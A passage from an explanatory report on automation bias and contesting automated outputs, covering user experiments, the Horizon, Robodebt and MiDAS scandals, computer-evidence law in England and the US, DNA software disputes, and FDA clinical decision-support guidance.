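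Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Written explanations made no clear difference to either figure, but they did reduce reading. 83% of the people who got no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. The experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped, since everyone had them. The alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which is easier to choose in an experiment than in an office where other cases are waiting.

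### Thinking before seeing the advice

A designer can also make people think about the case before they see the verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion, which were to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The paper calls these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

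This table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace:

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did much better on the questions where the suggestions were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people somewhat worse at using right suggestions. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures in the table imply that people who got right suggestions answered correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without forcing. Forcing therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with an accusation of fraud.

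Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. This is another reason not to choose a display by asking users which they prefer.

A person who forms a view before seeing the system's verdict should be able to record "I can't tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated that answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. If a caseworker has already written that the file contains too little to judge, a confident verdict will at least conflict with that note.

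### Choosing what to display

| Display | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Staff can compare it with a threshold and with past outcomes | Different people read the same number differently |
| A word, such as "high" | It is quick to read | It may cover anything from 60% to 99% |
| A warning about missing inputs | Staff can often find the missing input | They may not know how much it matters |
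| The evidence first, then the verdict | Staff form their own view | It takes time and is less popular |
| No verdict below a threshold | Nobody can copy a doubtful verdict | Staff may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong |

Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence in words because people disagree about what the numbers mean. A confidence of 75% had counted as high in one earlier study and as medium in another. But a school whose threshold for calling the police is 20% can't tell whether "high" meets it. A good compromise might be to show the word along with how often similar alerts were real, for example "High: 30 of the last 100 alerts like this were real". The count also corrects an overconfident score, if somebody keeps the count up to date.

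The used-car experiment is the nearest test of warnings about missing inputs. Some participants saw the overall verdict along with two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. People followed the overall verdict more often when the two agreed, whether or not it was right, but their decisions didn't change when the two disagreed. Ignoring the disagreement was reasonable in this experiment, because the researchers had made the overall verdict right 75% of the time in both cases. But the participants didn't know that, and they might also have ignored a disagreement that made the overall verdict less reliable.

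Mishra and colleagues suggest stating what a disagreement means for the system's reliability, and a missing-input warning could also include this information. A doctor who sees only "Blood results missing" has to guess how much this affects accuracy. The warning could instead be "Blood results missing: accuracy without them is 72%, not 92%", using the invented hospital results from earlier.

Withholding doubtful verdicts sounds like the safest option, but it can change people's decisions in unexpected ways. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each. These were the results for the conditions that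 the AI mostly got wrong:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than they did without AI. They saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a prediction and may have taken it to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had, although the groups also differed in other ways, such as age and training.

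A real threshold would probably do worse, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A real system would still show wrong predictions that had high confidence scores.

An earlier experiment had a better result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that people judged wildlife conservation data more accurately when they knew the AI had deferred to them but didn't see its prediction. These people saw either the whole prediction or none of it, whereas the clinicians often saw predictions for some conditions beside a blank for another, which may have drawn their attention away from the blank. A hospital could try withholding all the predictions for a patient if one is doubtful, or requiring an explicit yes or no for each condition.

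Withholding advice can also affect how people treat the advice they get later. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of them. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, people who considered themselves financial experts accepted it 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38% if it hadn't. Among the others, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-described experts seem to have found an adviser that didn't comment on everything less tiring. But accepting the advice sometimes meant switching between two equally good options, so higher acceptance doesn't always mean a better decision.

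### Testing the person and the system together

These results vary so much with the task and the users that an organisation can't safely choose a display from published experiments alone. A rule that a human must oversee the system doesn't settle the matter either, because the human may accept its mistakes. The organisation has to test its own staff with its own system:

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes, including some with missing, stale and damaged inputs. Because the cases are closed, a wrong decision in the test harms nobody.
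2. Include enough cases in which the system's advice is wrong. Its own past mistakes are best, because mistakes that testers invent may be easier to spot.
3. Assign the cases at random so that some staff judge each one alone and others judge it with the system. Nobody should see the same case twice.
4. Use the display, time limit and workload that staff will have at work. Ask for an answer before the advice appears only if they will also give one at work, since this changes what they do.
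5. Count how often staff accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Compare their accuracy with that of staff working alone and that of the system alone.

Morey, Rayo and Woods add that testers should report results for good, mediocre and poor predictions separately, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. They also warn against just patching each failure a test reveals, since no test finds every failure. Staff need practice in noticing and recovering from mistakes that nobody predicted.

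Suppose a hospital tests whether doctors can tell which of 200 patients have sepsis. An automated system classifies 160 of the patients correctly and 40 incorrectly.

| Correct decisions | System right (160 patients) | System wrong (40 patients) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 160 | 0 | 160 (80%) |
| Doctors alone | 112 | 28 | 140 (70%) |
| Doctors with the system | 136 | 10 | 146 (73%) |

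If the hospital only compared doctors' results with and without the system, it would conclude that the system helps, because doctors get six more patients right with it. But doctors using the system get 14 fewer patients right than the system alone. They overrode the system 34 times, and in 24 of those cases the system had been right. They also accepted 30 of its 40 mistakes, although doctors working alone judged 28 of those 40 patients correctly. The doctors relied on the system too little in some cases and too much in others, so telling them to trust it more, or less, would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

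People using an AI's advice can be less accurate than the AI alone. In the used-car experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, but the people using it were right only 62% to 67%, depending on the display. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped them. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews randomised trials in which physicians with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone.

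The table doesn't prove that the hospital should remove the doctors. If the ten mistakes they corrected were missed cases of sepsis, and the 24 they introduced were needless blood tests, their review may be well worth keeping. It does more good than harm if correcting a mistake matters more than 2.4 times as much as avoiding a new one. There were also only 40 wrong suggestions, so the true rate at which doctors accept the system's mistakes could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

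The hospital also has to account for the extra mistakes it added to the test. If the system is wrong about only 5% of patients in normal use, and the doctors respond to its advice as they did in the test, they will be right 82% of the time with the system, compared with 95% for the system alone. Their behaviour might change, though, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

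Splitting the results by input quality might show where the doctors are useful. Suppose all ten of their corrections, but only two of their 24 mistaken overrides, involved patients whose blood results were missing. If the hospital sent the doctors only those patients and used the system's answer for the rest, it would get 168 of the 200 right, or 84%, which is better than either the doctors or the system alone. The hospital would have to test this rule on new cases, since it chose the rule after seeing the results.

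## Disputing an output that nobody can check

A doctor who doubts a sepsis score can examine the patient, but a person accused because of a computer record may have no way to check it, since the institution making the accusation often holds the records that could clear them. Public bodies in Britain, Australia and Michigan put hundreds of thousands of people in this position by treating a system's output as proof and leaving each person to disprove it.

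All three systems were ordinary software that did sums and applied fixed rules, so the trouble didn't depend on machine learning. They gave no confidence score that anyone could question, but the institutions treated their outputs as certain.

### Horizon

Sub-postmasters run Post Office branches as self-employed agents. From 1999, they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing amount from the sub-postmaster, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900.

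The cash figure was the weak input. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. A sub-postmaster could see the shortfall and some reports of the branch's transactions, but Fujitsu held the full audit record and a log of known errors. The Post Office often prosecuted people without asking for the audit record.

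Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked the court more than once to stop the case because the Post Office had not disclosed enough about Horizon, but the court refused. Her expert could suggest faults that might explain the shortfall, but without the data he couldn't show that any of them had occurred at her branch. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. That year, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a bug that affected dozens of branches. Notes of the meeting quoted in Fraser's judgment record a worry that news of the bug might affect current court cases.

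In the 2019 case, the Post Office's expert calculated that a bug was very unlikely to have affected any particular claimant's accounts. Fraser rejected the calculation. Even a correct figure would have been little use, because the Post Office prosecuted people whose branches showed a shortfall, not sub-postmasters chosen at random. As with the gun alerts, a system can be right about nearly every branch and still be wrong about most of the shortfalls it reports.

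Individual sub-postmasters had little chance of showing that a shortfall was false. The error log reached court only after 555 of them sued together. They settled in 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon and disclose its problems. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

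The statute left out prosecutions by the benefits department. The department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support and was still reviewing those cases late in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Other cases involve Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, telling the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although it had once told campaigners it had no information about the program. He also said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon.

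### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used income averaging to look for benefit overpayments. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

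Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100 (the rates are invented). They correctly report no earnings while unemployed, so they are entitled to the full amount. The tax office accurately records their income for the year as A$26,000, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all.

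In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" when used without other evidence. Payslips would have settled each case, but the department left recipients to find them when it could have asked employers. It pursued overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people had to find payslips at least five years old, and the average stood if they couldn't. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from answering the letters.

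People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia refers to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging while the scheme was running. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't bring the appeals that would have led to a public ruling. A successful appeal therefore cancelled only one debt, and the next person had to start from scratch without knowing that anyone had won.

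The scheme collapsed when Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, sued in the Federal Court. In 2019 the government conceded her case, and the court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income was not enough for an official to conclude that she owed a debt. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* summarises this as a ruling that the scheme was unlawful. The government then cancelled the debts based on averaging, and in 2020 it reached a class action settlement worth A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

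Sources differ on the number of victims. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people, while AAP reports more than A$750 million recovered from 381,000. Both can be right, because not everyone paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably because it defines victims more broadly.

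### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and when they differed, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without a person reviewing the case. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, that MiDAS also spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made with annual income.

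Even an accurate comparison couldn't have justified these findings, because fraud requires intent, and a difference between two wage figures may come from a typing error, a late bonus or a misunderstanding of the form. MiDAS sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. People had ten days to reply, and the system treated a missing reply as a reason to find fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking because they were back at work.

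According to the lawsuit, the notices didn't explain why the agency suspected fraud, so even people who read them in time had little to respond to. The agency demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and it collected by taking wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when money was taken from their pay, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

Another lawsuit led the agency to review its findings. It first looked at 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself, and 93% were wrong. By the end, it had reviewed 40,195 automated findings, and 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in a further 22,589 cases, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but having a person involved was not enough of a safeguard. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state,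 which agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### The English presumption that computers work

Misra at least had a trial, with lawyers and an expert, but the law on computer evidence in England and Wales had recently become less favourable to defendants. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that there was no reason to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record.

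In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It thought the requirement was increasingly impractical as computers became more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data people typed in. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches.

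The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Harris's *The use of computer evidence in court* (2025) points out that a defendant can rebut the presumption. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that the evidence for a rebuttal is unlikely to be available without access to the system, which was the problem Misra's expert faced.

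DIGIT reports that the government instead blames what went wrong in the Post Office cases on the Post Office's deliberate failure to examine and disclose the evidence, and believes that no change to the presumption can protect a court from a party that misleads it. This is partly right, because a prosecutor willing to mislead a court might also produce a witness to swear that the computer was working. Section 69 was also less strict than it sounds, because the House of Lords decided in 1993 that a store detective could give the necessary evidence about a shop's tills.

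Still, the presumption that the system was reliable determines who loses when nobody produces the error log. A missing log weakens the defence, so the institution is better off not looking for it. If the prosecution had to prove reliability instead, it would have a reason to find the log, because its case would be weaker without it.

Reform has made little progress. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, proposed putting the burden on the prosecution, with three tiers of scrutiny. The tiers would answer the objection that nearly all evidence now passes through a computer. Not every text message needs a software expert to confirm it, but a figure calculated by a program deserves much more attention when it is the only evidence of a crime.

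In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti and other peers proposed bringing back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, according to Parallel Parliament. By March they had a more flexible version, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a co-signatory, cited a letter from the minister about the rules in other countries, according to Parallel Parliament: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He added that criminal justice in those countries still functioned. This is a fair reply to the claim that stricter rules are unworkable, though French and German judges play a larger part in investigating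 cases, so the same rule might be more of a burden in England.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister seemed willing to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. The bill has since become law. But computer evidence isn't an item in the minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* or *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*. In March, the chair expected other court reforms to occupy the committee for months. In June, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so if the same reasoning applies, new rules couldn't remove it, though they could make prosecutors disclose more about a system.

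### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

US federal courts already require an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A program's output can avoid this test if the party offering it doesn't call an expert. For example, a police employee who only "pressed the button", as Furman (2026) puts it in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, might present a face-matching result. Judge Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules.

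The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

The Justice Department opposed the rule, arguing that existing rules already cover such evidence and that the new one would probably "create problems where few problems currently exist" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Litigators replied that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters, whether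 or not they supported the rule, found "machine-generated" too broad.

In May 2026, the committee revised the draft. Under the new version, whoever offers the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. They would also have to give the other side advance notice. The committee decided to consult specialists in AI and law before sending the new version out for comment.

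It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider, among other things, whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was already more than three years from taking effect.

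The revision also narrowed the rule by replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program like Horizon, which added up a branch's takings, may not qualify, even though people went to prison because of its errors. MiDAS probably would, since it made decisions, but most of its victims never reached a court where a rule of evidence could have helped them.

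### Source code and DNA mixtures

The most detailed disputes about access concern software for analysing DNA from several people, such as traces on the grip of a gun. The program calculates a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect and unknown others contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{only unknown people contributed})}$$

A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times as likely if the suspect contributed as if they didn't. The chance that the suspect is innocent also depends on the other evidence, so it isn't necessarily one in a million.

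Nobody can confirm the ratio by looking at the sample. Laboratories can mix DNA from known people and check that the program gives contributors high ratios and everyone else low ones. This is a good test of whether the program separates the two groups, but showing that a particular ratio should be a million rather than ten thousand is harder. Two well-made programs can give different ratios for the same sample because they model the data differently.

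Defendants have therefore asked for the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. Vendors answer that the code is a trade secret and that competitors could copy it. A California appeals court accepted this argument in People v. Chubbs in 2015 and refused access to the code of a program called TrueAllele. But in State v. Pickett in 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the code disclosed to the defence under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. Courts use such orders in disputes between rival companies, where the risk of copying is much greater, so secrecy seems a weak reason for refusing a defendant's expert access.

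A better objection to disclosing code is the time needed to review it. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, which its developer estimated would take one person eight and a half years to read. But a reviewer doesn't have to read every line. In a federal case in New York, Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on the evidence committee, ordered the city's laboratory to disclose the code of its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The defence's expert found a function, not mentioned in the published description of the method, that dropped some of the data from the calculation. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound, but even if they were, outsiders could not have learned from its validation studies how the program worked.

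Vendors and prosecutors also argue that validation studies make it unnecessary to examine the code. A Pennsylvania appeals court agreed in 2012 that scientists can test a program without reading its code. This argument depends on how closely the tests resemble the case. In 2016, a council of scientists advising the US president found good evidence that such programs were reliable on mixtures of three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In United States v. Gissantaner, the program STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million for a man who would have supplied only 7% of the DNA on a gun. The trial judge excluded the result, but an appeals court reversed this in 2021, partly because the laboratory had tested the program on mixtures with small contributors. Whether the court was right depends on those tests, not on the program's general success with easier mixtures.

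Reading the code isn't enough either. A reviewer may miss an error that would be obvious after running the program on a few hundred samples with known contributors. A defence expert who can do only one of the two should probably run the program.

### What a challenger should ask for

A person who disputes an output should make four requests, starting with the one that takes the least effort and is most likely to settle the matter. They should also ask the institution, in writing and as early as possible, not to delete anything. Some sub-postmasters lost access to their branch's papers on the day the Post Office suspended them.

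**1. The inputs used.** The challenger needs every figure and document that went into the output, with its date and source, in the form the system received it, because a summary could hide the fault. Someone accused under Robodebt would ask which earnings the system had used for each fortnight. If they saw A$1,000 in all 26, including those when they had no job, they would spot the mistake at once without knowing anything about the program.

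**2. The version and the error log.** If the inputs are right, the fault may be in the software. The challenger should ask which version produced the output, what faults anyone had reported in it and what later versions fixed. They should also ask who could change the records and whether anyone did. Fujitsu's log of known errors became some of the most important evidence in the 2019 trial, although the Post Office's side had at first dismissed it as a red herring. Such a log is usually much quicker to read than source code. If it lists a fault that fits the case, the challenger has a good reason to ask for the relevant code.

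**3. The error rate on similar cases.** An overall rate isn't enough, as the DNA mixtures show. The draft note to Rule 707 similarly tells judges to consider whether the system was tested in circumstances like those of the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. The challenger should also ask how the institution chose the cases it checked. Suppose it has sent out 1,000 demands, 50 people have appealed and 40 have won. The institution may claim an error rate of 4%, and the challenger may claim 80%. If someone then checks 100 of the other 950 at random and finds 30 wrong, the best estimate is about 33%. If the institution has never made such a check, it doesn't know its error rate, and the tribunal should hear that.

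**4. Someone outside the institution should recalculate the answer from the original records.** Running the same program on the same inputs shows only that it is consistent. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 every time, but a recalculation from the payslips reduces the A$5,850 debt to zero. An outsider can compare a branch's accounts with bank records and cash delivery slips, or send a DNA sample to a laboratory that uses a different program. In a New York murder case, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result for a sample that STRmix linked to the defendant, Oral Hillary. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't done its own validation, and Hillary was acquitted.

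An institution may refuse some of these requests, even where the person has a statutory right to an explanation. The challenger can then ask the court or tribunal to give the output less weight, or none. Similarly, the draft note to Rule 707 says that when nobody can explain how an AI works, the court should in most cases find that its method has not been shown to be reliable, though an expert can overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. In a dispute over a benefits debt, if the department can't produce evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight, it hasn't shown that they were overpaid.

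## Meeting what regulators require

A person who disputes an output usually gets to see the inputs only after the harm, if at all. Regulation can make developers and users disclose more at the outset. Some rules require a stated error rate. Others require a basis that a professional can review, a human who can override the system, or reasons for the person affected. A system can meet one of these requirements without revealing that an important input was missing.

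### A 94% score with a blood result missing

Suppose a tired patient has a blood test, and her clinic's software reports "iron deficiency anaemia, 94%" and recommends iron tablets. Her result for ferritin, a protein that indicates how much iron the body has stored, never arrived, so the software filled in a typical value. She might instead have thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition that can produce a similar blood count and that iron tablets don't treat.

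The vendor has tested 1,000 outputs with a score of 94%:

| Ferritin result | Outputs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 960 | 912 | 95% |
| Missing | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but for this patient it should be about 70%.

This table shows how the main American and European rules would apply to her case. For the credit and bank rules, the missing input is a loan applicant's income record instead of the ferritin result.

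| Rule | Main demand | Status | Would it expose the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on medical decision support | A basis the clinician can review | Guidance on a binding statute | Yes, if the developer follows it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Stated accuracy and known limits | Law, not yet applicable | In the instructions, but not necessarily beside her result |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A human who can override | Law, not yet applicable | Not by itself |
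| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | Law, start date open to argument | Possibly for a borrower, probably not for this patient |
| EU data protection law | An explanation of how the system used the person's data | Law, in force | Probably, if the person asks |
| US credit law | Specific reasons for a refusal | Law, in force | Sometimes |
| US bank guidance | Model checks in proportion to risk | Guidance | Only if the bank looks for it |
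| US administrative law | A decision reasoned from evidence | Law, in force | Only if someone challenges the decision |

### A basis that the clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
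2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

These criteria are binding because they are in the statute. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. It is guidance, so "should" means that FDA recommends something but doesn't require it. Developers can meet the fourth criterion in ways the guidance doesn't describe if the professional can still review the basis for the software's recommendations.

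The first two criteria concern the kind of data the software analyses. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The clinic's software meets both criteria because it uses ordinary laboratory results. Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should list the required inputs and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. With each output, the software should show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns,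 such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows whether any expected input is missing from the patient's record. Another uses the daily step counts of people with lung disease and reports how many days have no data.

The FDA also describes a tool for following up mammograms, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The tool fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

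If the clinic's vendor follows these recommendations, the doctor learns that the ferritin result is missing and can order the test again. The doctor may not learn that accuracy falls to 70% without it, because the FDA asks for study results and limitations but not specifically for accuracy with each input removed.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also considers how automated the software is, and warns that automation bias grows when people have to act quickly. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it displays every input. This makes sense, because doctors without time to check those inputs have little besides the alarm's track record to rely on.

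FDA treats software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours as a device, but doesn't intend to regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA doesn't specify how far ahead a prediction must look to escape review.

A rule may also have little effect in hospitals if it is weakly enforced. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, brought tools for predicting sepsis and stroke under its oversight. But in *Bridging the gap*, Corso, Kim and colleagues describe enforcement as low-intensity and worry about patient safety, particularly where high-risk software shapes standard care. They propose publicly disclosing which decision-support software is in use.

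### Single recommendations

The biggest change from FDA's 2022 guidance concerns software that gives one answer. Under the old guidance, software was a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single specific output instead of a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger found that FDA had removed both statements. FDA still holds that a specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, and FDA can decide to enforce the rules later.

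Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the case for the change. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, adding unsuitable ones to make a list doesn't help the doctor. Critics of the 2022 version also thought FDA had read too much into the plural "recommendations" in the statute. Covington is a law firm that advises companies on these rules, but the point about unsuitable options is a good one. AEI, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that classifying advanced tools as devices could keep them out of medical record systems, where they could combine a patient's data and might be most useful.

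The first objection is that FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a physician's commentary on KevinMD, warns that commercial pressure will encourage developers to interpret the term generously. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), University of Maryland researchers Goodman and Morgan expect many generative tools to reach clinics without FDA review. They argue that AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at passing medical exams, and that companies may have little incentive to fix this without regulatory pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome parts of the change but question whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also find it unusual that FDA didn't ask for public comment first.

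In the anaemia case, overconfidence also makes the software look more eligible for lenient treatment. FDA's example of an acceptable single diagnosis is one where the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software's 94% confidence in iron deficiency implies a 6% chance of any other diagnosis, but without the ferritin result that chance is about 30%. A developer could avoid this problem by programming the software to list possible diagnoses whenever a required input is missing. With that condition, the relaxation seems reasonable for decisions that can wait, because the doctor still gets the basis for the recommendation under the fourth criterion.

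The fourth criterion is harder to apply to language models. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that these models fail it because the reasons they give are just more output, and their citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The citations are the bigger problem, because a doctor can check a laboratory result without the model's reasons but may not have time to open every citation.

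The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 (announced in FDA, 2026). According to Taylor (2026), the agency plans to draft advice on these devices and finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

Software can also influence care without a regulator having reviewed it. NarxCare uses a secret formula to give patients a risk score for opioid use. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* reports that the product has bypassed review before sale, even though clinicians may be unable to examine the basis for a score. The paper adds that more and more patients are reportedly being refused pain treatment because of their scores.

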